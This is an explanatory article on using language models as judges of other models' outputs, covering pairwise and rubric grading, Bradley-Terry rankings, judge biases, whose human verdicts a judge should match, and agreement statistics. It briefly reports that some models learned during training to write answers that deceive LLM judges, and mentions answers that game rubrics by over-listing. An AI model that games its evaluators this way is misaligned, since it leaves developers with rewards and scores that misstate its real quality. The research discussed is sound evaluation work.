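# What it means to align an LLM judge with human judgement, and whether preferences that people share with it should be corrected

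## How language models are used as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades text, usually text that another language model wrote. It takes a question, one or two answers and grading instructions, and returns a score or the letter of the better answer. The practice spread in 2023, when existing tests no longer covered much of what chatbots could do. A short program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key, but it can't tell which of two travel posts about Hawaii is better. People can, but they are slow and expensive. For AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for chatbots, a thousand comparisons by crowd workers cost $300 and would have taken a typical worker about ten hours. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, did the same job for under $14 in 24 minutes.

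Researchers still check a judge against human labels, which are people's recorded verdicts on the same answers, and call the judge "aligned" when it agrees with them. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) explain in *PromptOps* that the word in this sense covers only agreement with human judgments on the task at hand, not whether the underlying model is safe or well behaved.

### Pairs, scores and rubrics

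There are two basic ways to ask an LLM judge for a verdict, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tests both. In one of them, pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The paper's prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model first writes a short explanation, then gives its verdict as A, B, or C for a tie. The prompt also tells the model not to let the order of the answers, the names of the assistants or the length of the answers affect the verdict. It is awkward to ask the judge to consider detail but ignore length, because more detail takes more words.

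In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and rates it, for example from 1 to 10. With many models, this requires fewer judgements than comparing every pair. Ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, while the number of single grades grows in proportion to the number of models. However, single grades can miss small differences between two answers, and they may shift when the judge model changes.

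Either form can include a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues found this useful in mathematics, where GPT-4 would accept wrong answers to problems it could solve on its own. GPT-4 failed in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution it had written beforehand, without seeing the candidate answers.

A rubric splits the judge's overall verdict into smaller ones. The evaluator lists criteria, has the judge check the answer against each, and combines the results into one number. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for this kind of grading, includes a test on 402 prompts with an average of about seven expert-curated yes/no criteria each.

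### Ranking models and training them

The first big use of judges is to rank models. A developer wants to know which of two versions of a chatbot is better, and the public wants a table comparing all chatbots. AlpacaEval serves both purposes. Each model answers the same 805 instructions, and a judge compares its answers with those of a baseline model.

Judges also supply the reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can often compute the score by checking the result. For open-ended tasks there may be nothing to check against, so developers have turned to rubrics, with an LLM judge assessing the criteria (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in medicine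 and science. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, their best variant beat models trained on a judge's direct overall ratings by up to 31% in relative terms. The judging for a 50-step training run in *Autorubric* cost only about $12.

A judge's preferences matter more when its scores are used to train a model than when they are used to rank models. If a judge overrates long answers, a leaderboard based on its scores will be somewhat inaccurate, but a model trained on those scores is rewarded for writing long answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that some models even learned in training to write answers that deceive LLM judges.

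### Where the human labels come from

Three groups of people supply most of the labels in this literature.

The largest group of human judges is the crowd that votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models side by side. The visitor can keep chatting before pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so reputation can't sway it. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that about 90,000 users had cast around 240,000 votes by January 2024. Nobody gives these voters a grading standard. The site's builders chose pairwise votes partly because it is hard to hold so many different people to one rubric.

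Paid annotators work on a fixed set of questions. The labels behind AlpacaEval came from 16 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who were paid $21 an hour. On about 650 of the instructions, four workers each judged the same pair of answers, which shows how often they differ.

The "expert-level" labellers used by Zheng and colleagues were mostly graduate students. Chiang and colleagues also used graduate students, who reviewed a sample of Arena battles and checked the facts with a search engine, spending three to five minutes on each battle. The crowd's votes matched these experts' verdicts 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the expert and the models. The two experts agreed with each other in 90% of battles in one set and 79% in the other. A GPT-4 judge agreed with the crowd 76% of the time in both sets. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap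 between crowd and experts to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

### Win rates and the Bradley-Terry model

A pile of verdicts has to become a score somehow, and the simplest score is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against some fixed opponent. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write it as

$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right]$$

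where $x$ is an instruction, $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of the model $m$ and the baseline $b$, and $f$ is the judge's verdict, either a plain 0 or 1 or a probability that $m$'s answer is better. If the judge returns 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three instructions, the win rate is 60%. A model against itself gets 50%.

A win rate means little without the name of the opponent. GPT-4 won 95.3% of its comparisons on the first AlpacaEval leaderboard, where the opponent was an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. On the second leaderboard it won 23.6%, against the newer GPT-4 Turbo. (The judge changed too, but a stronger opponent would pull the number down in any case.)

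The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gets round this by giving every contestant a score on one common scale. The probability that model $m$ beats model $m'$ depends only on the difference between their scores $\xi$:

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_m - \xi_{m'})}}$$

Suppose model A has a score of 1.0, B has 0.5 and C has 0. The difference between A and B is 0.5, and $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$ is about 0.62, so A should beat B in about 62% of comparisons. B should beat C equally often, because the difference is the same. The difference between A and C is 1.0, so A should beat C in about 73% of comparisons. Adding 10 to all three scores wouldn't change these percentages, so whoever estimates the scores can set one model's score to zero and measure the others relative to it.

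To estimate the scores from recorded votes, a program searches for the scores that make those votes most probable. Models A and C can be compared this way even if no one has voted between them directly, provided that both have been compared with B. The method assumes that one number per model is enough to represent people's preferences. If people tended to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores could reproduce that pattern.

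Arena's *FAQ* says its leaderboard uses the Bradley-Terry model, which can easily include extra features, and that the site uses these to adjust for style. Developers also use the Bradley-Terry model to train reward models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) distinguishes the two uses. A leaderboard compares a limited number of language models, so estimating a score for each is enough. In reward modelling, each item scored is a single answer to a single prompt, and developers need a network that can predict scores for answers nobody has voted on.

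### MT-Bench and the 80% claim

Much of the trust in LLM judges goes back to one result from June 2023. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from roleplay to mathematics. Six models answered them, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as an assistant. Several LLM judges and 58 human labellers then compared the answers, and the labellers cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other.

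The figures for the first round of questions look like this:

| Who agrees with whom | Ties counted | Ties left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 with people | 66% | 85% |
| People with people | 63% | 81% |
| Two random judges | 33% | 50% |

The well-known 80% figure comes from the right-hand column, which leaves out ties. To guard against order effects, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the answers swapped, and recorded a tie whenever GPT-4's verdict changed. Leaving out ties therefore also leaves out the pairs on which GPT-4 was inconsistent, and reduces the number of votes in the comparison from 1,343 to 859. GPT-4's parity with people holds in both columns, so it is better supported than the 80% figure, which holds only when ties are left out.

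An LLM judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Suppose each person sides with the majority 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two people then give the same verdict in 82% of cases (both with the majority, or both against it), while a judge that always followed the majority would match a random person in 90%. Agreement also depends on how much the compared models differ in strength. GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time on pairs of similar strength and nearly always on the most lopsided pairs, so including weak models in a benchmark makes the judge look more reliable than it is on close comparisons.

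None of this slowed adoption. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) calls LLM judging the dominant way of evaluating language model output. It tested five later judges on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and found that, counting ties, they agreed with people 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge and the prompting. GPT-4's agreement with people was roughly the same in 2023.

### What sways a judge

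Judges also respond to things other than the quality of an answer. Four features come up again and again:

- Length: when Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of their own list items, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 fell for the padding 91% of the time and GPT-4 9%.
- Formatting: four of Soumik's five judges chose an answer in markdown (headings, bold text, bullet points) over the same content in plain prose in 73% to 97% of pairs, against 57% for two human annotators.
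- Position: with no option to call a tie, swapping the order of two summaries flipped between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge, in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026).
- The judge's own outputs: in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it, and hiding the models' names did little to change that.

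The size of these effects varies widely between judges. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the rate at which a judge chose the first answer differed from one half by 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Three of Soumik's judges favoured padded answers, while GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter version. Rubrics don't reliably prevent self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own outputs when grading criterion by criterion.

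Hardly anyone would defend a judge that prefers an answer because it is on the left, since position has no bearing on quality. Length is a harder case, because people like long answers too. In AlpacaEval's data, when one answer was clearly longer than the other, the GPT-4 judge preferred the longer one 68% of the time and the crowd workers did so 64% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer matched the majority of the workers in 62.2% of cases. A single worker matched the majority of the other three only slightly more often, in 65.7% of cases, and the GPT-4 judge's figure was 69.2%.

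AlpacaEval at first did not correct for length, because people, like the LLM judge, tended to prefer longer answers. Its developers were never quite comfortable with this decision, and suspected that the preference came more from how they had collected the labels than from what people really want. Dubois and colleagues later added a version of the benchmark that controls for length.

Whether this judge is biased depends on what it is compared with. It prefers the longer answer 68% of the time, which is 18 points above an even split and 4 points above the 64% rate of the people it stands in for. Lowering its rate to 50% would remove the preference for longer answers but leave the judge 14 points below those people, so whether to make that correction is an open question.

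## Whose judgement the judge is meant to match

The crowd workers behind AlpacaEval's labels often disagreed, so "matching people" could mean several things. A developer might want the judge to predict what one particular user will think of an answer, what most of a crowd thinks, or how the crowd divides. The developer might trust experts more than the crowd. Or they might have a written evaluation policy, such as a shop's rules for what counts as a rude reply, and collect human labels only as examples of how that policy applies.

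These targets coincide when everyone agrees. Suppose instead that ten raters compare answers A and B, and six of them prefer A:

| Target | What a perfect judge returns |
| --- | --- |
| One user's verdict | A for six of the raters, B for the other four |
| The majority of the crowd | A |
| The full spread of verdicts | 60% for A, 40% for B |
| The experts' verdict | Whichever answer the experts chose |
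| A written policy | Whichever answer the policy favours |

The last two rows can give a different answer from the vote. Suppose the question is medical, A contains a wrong dose, and only four raters noticed. Doctors would choose B, and B would also win under a policy that an answer with a dangerous error always loses.

A judge that matches the majority also scores differently on agreement with individual raters from one that matches the spread of their preferences. If 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, a judge that always returns A agrees with a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time. A judge that returns A in 60% of its runs and B in 40% reproduces the spread exactly, but agrees with a random rater only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. So a developer who picks judges by this agreement rate will pick the one that hides the disagreement among raters. The majority can also change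 from one panel to another. Even if 60% of all possible raters prefer A, a new panel of ten will give B the majority about 17% of the time and split evenly about 20% of the time.

An LLM judge assigns a probability to each possible verdict before it writes one, but most set-ups keep only the most probable verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average verdict, weighted by these probabilities, is a consistently better estimate of human preference. However, if a judge gives a verdict a probability of 60%, that is the model's own chance of giving that verdict, which need not equal the share of people who would agree with it.

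### Readers who disagree about stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how much a judge can differ from a divided group of readers. The researchers tested whether models trained to reason at length before answering also write better fiction. They used three pairs of models, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same company. They gave every pair the same 20 story premises, mostly from a writing forum on Reddit, which produced 60 pairs of stories.

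Seven undergraduates in English and psychology read every pair without knowing which model had written which story. They had to pick the better story, with no ties allowed, on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity, and then overall.

The judge was a set of Llama and Qwen models that rated each story from 1 to 5 on the same five qualities. The story with the higher average counted as the judge's preference. This judge had done reasonably well on an older collection of stories, where its ratings had a correlation of 0.644 with people's average ratings. On the new pairs it went badly wrong:

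| Match-up | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Judge's choices of the reasoning model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 (automatic reasoning length) against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

Two readers gave the same answer 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for coin flips. The judge agreed with people 64.9% of the time, but only 30% on overall preference in the DeepSeek pairs.

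The 64.9% doesn't show that the judge understood the readers better than they understood each other. In the DeepSeek pairs, the judge chose R1 19 times out of 20, and the readers gave R1 60 of their 140 votes. If the judge's choices were compared with individual votes, agreement would be at least 38%. The 30% agreement on these pairs therefore presumably comes from a comparison with the majority verdict on each pair, which counts a 4–3 split the same as a 7–0 one.

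According to the study, the readers were expressing different tastes rather than guessing. For six of the seven, the overall choice closely followed at least one of the five qualities, and readers differed in which qualities mattered to them. Two relied mostly on engagement and authenticity, for instance, while two others gave weight to nearly all the qualities. Their written comments also fit this explanation, since some readers valued a clear narrative and others wanted emotional immediacy.

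This is decent evidence that the readers weren't clicking at random, but a reader who picks a favourite first and then fills in the other answers to match would look just as consistent. The study also cites three pairs on which all seven readers agreed. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since seven people flipping coins would agree on about one pair in 60. Asking the same readers to judge the same pairs again a few weeks later would be a better test.

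Either way, the judge's verdicts showed no sign of the division among readers. This is partly because the researchers counted every higher score as a win, which gave R1 a 95% win rate even though the judge rated its stories on average only 0.21 points above V3's on the five-point scale. Reporting the margin would have hidden less of the disagreement, but the judge would still have favoured R1, while the readers slightly favoured V3. With only seven students and 20 premises, the readers' 42.9% rate of choosing R1 is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 27% to 58%), but the judge's 95% is far outside that interval.

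### Items with more than one defensible rating

The ban on ties may have created some of the readers' disagreement. A reader who finds two stories equally good still has to pick one, and that pick looks the same in the data as a strong preference. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Rating indeterminacy is their term for cases where a single rater could reasonably give an item more than one rating, perhaps because the instructions are vague or context is missing. They distinguish a rater's forced choice from the response set, which contains every rating the rater finds reasonable.

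This matters for the ten raters from before, because they could reach a 6–4 vote for A in two ways. Perhaps six think only A is defensible and four think only B is, so 40% of the raters accept B. Or perhaps two think only A is defensible, while the other eight would accept either verdict and split evenly when they have to choose, so 80% accept B.

Guerdan and colleagues write the vote shares as a matrix multiplied by the shares of raters with each response set. For the mostly indifferent group this gives

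$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.5\\0&1&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0\\0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The vector on the right gives the shares of raters who accept only A, only B, and both. The matrix shows how each kind of rater votes, with those who accept both choosing A half the time. The divided group's vector, (0.6, 0.4, 0), produces the same votes. Guerdan and colleagues prove that vote shares determine the response sets only if the task has a separate option for every possible set. Here the task would need a tie button, with instructions to press it whenever both verdicts are reasonable.

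They argue that a judge should match people's response sets, so that whoever uses the judge can decide how to treat unclear cases. A moderator may want to remove any comment that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading, while someone estimating how often a chatbot is toxic may want to count only the clear cases. A judge that has learned to match forced choices doesn't leave them that decision, because it resolves unclear cases however the raters happened to.

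In tests on 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a judge by its agreement with forced choices could lead to a judge that performed up to 31% worse than one chosen by response sets. On a toxicity task, the judge that ranked second worst by forced choices ranked best by response sets. These results depend on how the researchers modelled people's response sets, because the human data contained only forced choices. They tried a range of values for how often a person who gave the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one, and took that range from the behaviour of the LLM judges. The loss could therefore be as large as 31% if people vary as much as the judges do. Evaluators can check their own task by collecting both kinds of rating on a small sample, and about 100 items were enough in these tests.

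### Users and onlookers

Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, while the workers who labelled AlpacaEval's data judged answers to other people's. There is some evidence that who wrote the prompt affects the judgement.

In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers chat with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B for about ten turns and then rate the conversation from 1 to 5. For 96 of the 314 conversations, three other people read the transcript and rated it as if they had been the user. The rank correlation between the users' and readers' preference ratings was 0.14 for conversations about emotional experiences and 0.35 for those about general-knowledge topics, where 1 means the two sets of ratings put the conversations in the same order and 0 means no relation.

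Onlookers were particularly poor at judging style as users saw it. Users liked a conversation much more when they felt that the chatbot talked the way they did (correlations of 0.75 and 0.67), but onlookers' ratings of that similarity had no positive correlation with users' ratings in the emotional conversations and almost none in the others. One user, whose husband had thrown a surprise party for her fiftieth birthday, gave the chatbot 5 out of 5 for matching her style, while the three onlookers gave it 2, 2 and 4.

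Some of this gap must be noise. The onlookers agreed poorly with one another, which limits how strongly an average of three of their ratings can correlate with anything else. But an LLM judge is an onlooker too, since it reads a transcript of someone else's conversation. Numaya and colleagues also had GPT-4o score how well the chatbot matched the user's style. In the general-knowledge conversations, these scores correlated at 0.47 with onlookers' preferences and 0.27 with users'. A judge validated against onlookers' labels could therefore look better than it would if validated against users' own.

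A judge that is supposed to match one user's verdict needs to know something about that user. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use such information. It used invented users, each with about 200 value statements drawn from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and four style preferences. Given the whole profile, the best models picked the answer that the user should prefer less than 75% of the time. Given only the relevant statements, they were right more than 99% of the time. The 99% is partly a result of selection, because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when it saw just the relevant statements. The drop below 75% is more informative, and suggests that these models have trouble finding what matters in a long profile.

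Without a user profile, the models tended to favour long, confident answers and secular values. A judge that knows nothing about the user therefore matches some users better than others.

### Annotation policies

A company that runs a chatbot wants to know whether a reply follows its rules, and may not care what any particular person thinks of it. Kleinkop and colleagues, whose narrow definition of alignment came up earlier, treat human labels as evidence of an "intended human evaluation policy", as do Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*. Both papers use FairBotBench, a set of online-shopping conversations in which three annotators rated each chatbot reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization.

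Kleinkop and colleagues average the three annotators' ratings. Janusko and colleagues also round the average to a whole number, because they want to model the policy rather than the individual annotators. If the annotators give 2, 2 and 5, the judge's target is 3, a score none of them chose. Averaging makes sense if the annotators share a rule and sometimes misapply it. But if they understand bias differently, the 3 doesn't show that one of them saw no problem at all.

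A company can test whether a judge meets the narrow definition without first settling what people in general value, but under this definition a judge can be perfectly aligned with a bad policy.

Janusko and colleagues adapted small open models with soft prompt tuning. This method puts a sequence of trainable vectors (32 in the main experiments) before the judge's text input and adjusts them to bring the judge's ratings closer to the human ones, without changing the model itself. For all four models and all three qualities, the tuned judges agreed with the human ratings better than the same models given a short rubric. They also agreed better than the models given the longer guideline written for the annotators. For Qwen 3.5 9B, vectors trained and tested without a written rubric did at least as well as vectors combined with one.

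So the judges learned something from the labels that they hadn't learned from the guideline. Part of it was probably just which end of the scale was which. A toxicity score of 5 meant "not toxic", and Llama 3.1 8B with the short rubric seems to have partly reversed the scale. The judges may also have learned where annotators draw the line between a 3 and a 4. Janusko and colleagues couldn't separate knowledge of the task from the annotators' habits. This limits what labels can reveal about a policy, because averaging removes one annotator's quirks but keeps any habit that all three share.

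Kleinkop and colleagues ran into a related problem when they updated a judge's instructions as new labels came in. In one set of runs, repeatedly rewriting the rubric brought the judge's error 58% below that of the original prompt. When the researchers abruptly changed the mix of conversations, the error rose to 12% above the original prompt's, and after further updates it ended up 25% below. The rewritten rubric had apparently fitted recent cases more than the policy behind them, though they don't claim to have proved this.

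Writing the policy down more carefully sounds like the obvious remedy, but it doesn't always work. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editor model clarified the wording of rubrics without using human labels. The judges then agreed more with one another, but not with people. A judge may not even be following the text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which shares its main title with the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, describes a test on 1,000 medical conversations in which researchers reversed the meaning of the grading criterion and left everything else alone. The verdict should have flipped every time. It flipped in 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. (A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty despite a manual check.)

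This also affects evaluations that aim to match experts, because experts often contribute by writing criteria. *RubricCraft* (2026) lists several such benchmarks. Doctors wrote the criteria for HealthBench, and PaperBench, which tests whether AI can replicate research, uses rubrics developed with the original papers' authors. A judge that applies these rubrics correctly matches what the experts wrote in advance, but the experts might judge the answers differently after reading them.

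### Criteria that change during grading

An early study suggests that people who build LLM products often have no policy in mind before they start labelling, although treating labels as samples of a policy assumes that they do. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine of these developers use EvalGen, a tool that drafts automatic checks and keeps the ones that best fit the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. Their task was to check a model's attempts to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

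In a study by Shankar and colleagues, two participants began with the rule that everything extracted had to be a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of it was. Others added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and some went back to change earlier grades. The researchers call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading. One participant twice marked an output as bad without thinking it was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. A judge trained on those grades would learn a rule the participant no longer believed in.

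Even when a criterion stayed stable, participants could disagree about what it meant. All nine wanted to keep hashtags out of the results, but one thought "#Nike" shouldn't produce an entity at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check for the hash character, which fitted only the participant who wanted to keep "Nike".

A study of nine people working on one task for about an hour can't show how common criteria drift is, or whether it stops after a few hundred grades. How to treat the early grades depends on why the criteria change. If people are discovering what they wanted all along, their later grades are better evidence of what the judge should match, and they should redo the early ones. But going from "all proper nouns" to "mostly proper nouns" looks more like relaxing the standard to suit the model, which would give a weaker model an easier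 test. A developer comparing two models could guard against this by looking at outputs from both and settling the criteria before collecting the labels used for the comparison.

Later work has mostly accepted that criteria change and tried to use this. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that adds criteria during training as new answers expose new weaknesses. One added criterion penalizes answers that list too many things, a way of gaming a rubric. *RubricCraft* names EvalGen as its closest precedent. Kleinkop and colleagues cite Shankar and colleagues in arguing that a judge needs regular maintenance. But in their experiments, the conversations changed while the human ratings of each conversation stayed fixed. If annotators change their minds, updating the judge on the old labels won't help, and someone has to grade the old answers again.

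## How agreement between judge and people is measured

Once a developer has decided whose verdicts a judge should match, they need to measure how closely it matches them. Researchers use several measures, and the same judge can score very well on one and very badly on another.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same verdict:

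$$P_o = \frac{\text{number of agreements}}{\text{number of items}}$$

Percent agreement is easy to understand, but it can reward a judge for always giving the common answer. Suppose people flag 10 of 100 chatbot replies as toxic. A judge that never flags anything agrees with them on 90 replies. A second judge flags 10 replies, including four that people flagged. It agrees with people on those four and on the 84 replies that neither flagged, so it scores 88%, two points lower than the judge that found no toxic replies.

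Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Here $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of items that the two raters put in category $k$. The second judge and the people each flag 10% of replies, so $P_e = 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$ and kappa is $(0.88 - 0.82)/0.18$, or about 0.33. The judge that never flags anything gets a kappa of 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative one means less agreement than chance would give.

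On a rating scale, plain kappa penalizes a 4 against a 5 as much as a 1 against a 5, so researchers often use a weighted version whose penalty grows with the distance between the scores. When there are more than two raters, or when some raters skipped some items, they can use Krippendorff's alpha, which is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected from chance.

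### Correlation, and a judge that is one point too generous

Pearson's correlation measures whether the judge's scores $x_i$ rise and fall in step with the human scores $y_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Take a judge that always gives one point more than people do:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
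| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In both rows the scores lie −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 from the row's average, so $r = 5/\sqrt{5 \times 5} = 1$. Percent agreement is 0, and kappa is about −0.23. The judge's extra point does no harm if the developer only wants to know which answer is best, but if the developer blocks every answer that scores below 3, the judge will let through an answer that people gave a 2.

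SummEval is a collection of machine-written news summaries that people rated from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, found that three models used as judges matched individual people's fluency scores less than 5% of the time. The researchers then used a sample of human labels to convert the judges' scores, in effect replacing each score a judge gave with the score people most often gave to the items that received it. Agreement rose to about 80% for all three models, with no change to the models.

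Percent agreement can't establish that the judge could assess fluency but misused the scale, although the result looks that way. If people gave most summaries the same fluency score, the conversion could reach 80% by returning that score every time. The three models ended up within about half a point of each other, as one would expect in that case. Kappa would distinguish between these explanations, since a judge that always returns one score gets a kappa of 0.

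### Calibration error

Some judges return a probability that people will prefer answer A. To check these probabilities, an evaluator sorts the pairs into bins by the judge's probability and compares the average probability in each bin, $\bar{p}_b$, with the share of human verdicts for A in that bin, $\bar{y}_b$. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs $n_b$ in each bin:

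$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar{p}_b-\bar{y}_b\right|$$

Suppose a judge assigns a 90% probability that people prefer answer A in each of 50 pairs, and a 60% probability in each of another 50. People actually prefer A in 70% of the first group and 60% of the second. The judge is overconfident by 0.2 on the first group and has no gap on the second, so its calibration error, the average of the two gaps, is 0.1.

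Calibration error suits a developer who wants the judge to reproduce a 6–4 split, because it doesn't penalize a judge for reporting 60%. But it shouldn't be the only measure. If the order of the answers is random, people will prefer the one in position A about half the time, so a judge that reports 50% for every pair will have a calibration error near zero even though its output never shows which answer people prefer.

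### Ranking models

All of these statistics can be computed on single answers or pairs, which makes them measures of instance-level agreement. Someone who runs a leaderboard cares more about whether the judge puts the models in the right order, and that is system-level agreement. The evaluator averages the judge's verdicts for each model and ranks the models by the result, does the same with the human verdicts, and compares the two rankings. With $n$ models and no tied ranks, Spearman's rank correlation is

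$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_m$ is the difference between model $m$'s two ranks. (Kendall's tau, a common alternative, takes the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total.) Dubois and colleagues reported the benefit of their length correction in this way, as a rise from 0.94 to 0.98 in the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena.

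A judge can rank models in the same order as people do and still disagree with them on many individual pairs of answers. Suppose three models answer 100 prompts, and people compare every pair of answers to each prompt. They prefer A to B on 70 prompts, B to C on 70, and A to C on 80. A judge that matches the human verdict only 60% of the time, with random errors, will still rank the models A, B, C, because it will prefer A to B on about $0.6 \times 70 + 0.4 \times 30 = 54$ prompts, B to C on 54, and A to C on 56.

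| Model | Average win rate, people | Average win rate, first judge | Average win rate, second judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 75% | 55% | 75% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 37% |
| C | 25% | 45% | 38% |

The first judge disagrees with people on 120 of the 300 comparisons and still has a rank correlation of 1. The second judge disagrees with them on only 26 prompts, where people preferred B's answer and it prefers C's, perhaps because C writes longer answers. This judge agrees with people 91% of the time, but it ranks C above B, so its rank correlation is only 0.5.

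So random errors do much less damage to a ranking than errors that favour one model. But random errors still shrank people's 70–30 preference for A over B to 54–46, and detecting a margin that small takes about 30 times as many prompts. A high rank correlation on a few models can also easily arise by chance, since a random ordering of three models matches people's ranking one time in six.

### The human ceiling

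A judge's correlation of 0.4 with people might be poor or excellent, depending on how well people correlate with each other, which researchers often call the human ceiling. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that a human annotator wouldn't score perfectly against the majority label either, so a judge's accuracy means little without a person's score to compare it with.

The name "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because a judge can exceed it, for example by always siding with the majority. A judge can also exceed the ceiling when agreement is measured by correlation. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.47 because each person adds some noise to a shared opinion, a judge that returned the shared opinion without noise would correlate with each of them at $\sqrt{0.47}$, or about 0.69.

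The comparison is only fair if judge and person face the same target. Averaging several raters cancels some of their noise, so anything correlates better with an average than with a single rater. If raters are equally reliable and correlate with each other at $r_{HH}$, then a judge that correlates with single raters at $r_{LH}$ will correlate with the average of $k$ raters at

$$r_{LH}\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r_{HH}}}$$

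*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) includes a case where this would have reversed the conclusion. On one rubric, people correlated with each other at 0.474. Judges correlated with single people at 0.418 and with the average of the three raters at 0.519, as the formula predicts. Comparing 0.519 with 0.474 would wrongly suggest that judges agree with people more than people agree with each other. The fair procedure is to hold out one rater, average the others, and compare both the judge and the held-out rater with that average.

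*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of comparison to test 54 models as judges. The models scored 1,994 answers to factual questions, mostly about documents, with a correct answer for reference. Three trained annotators gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

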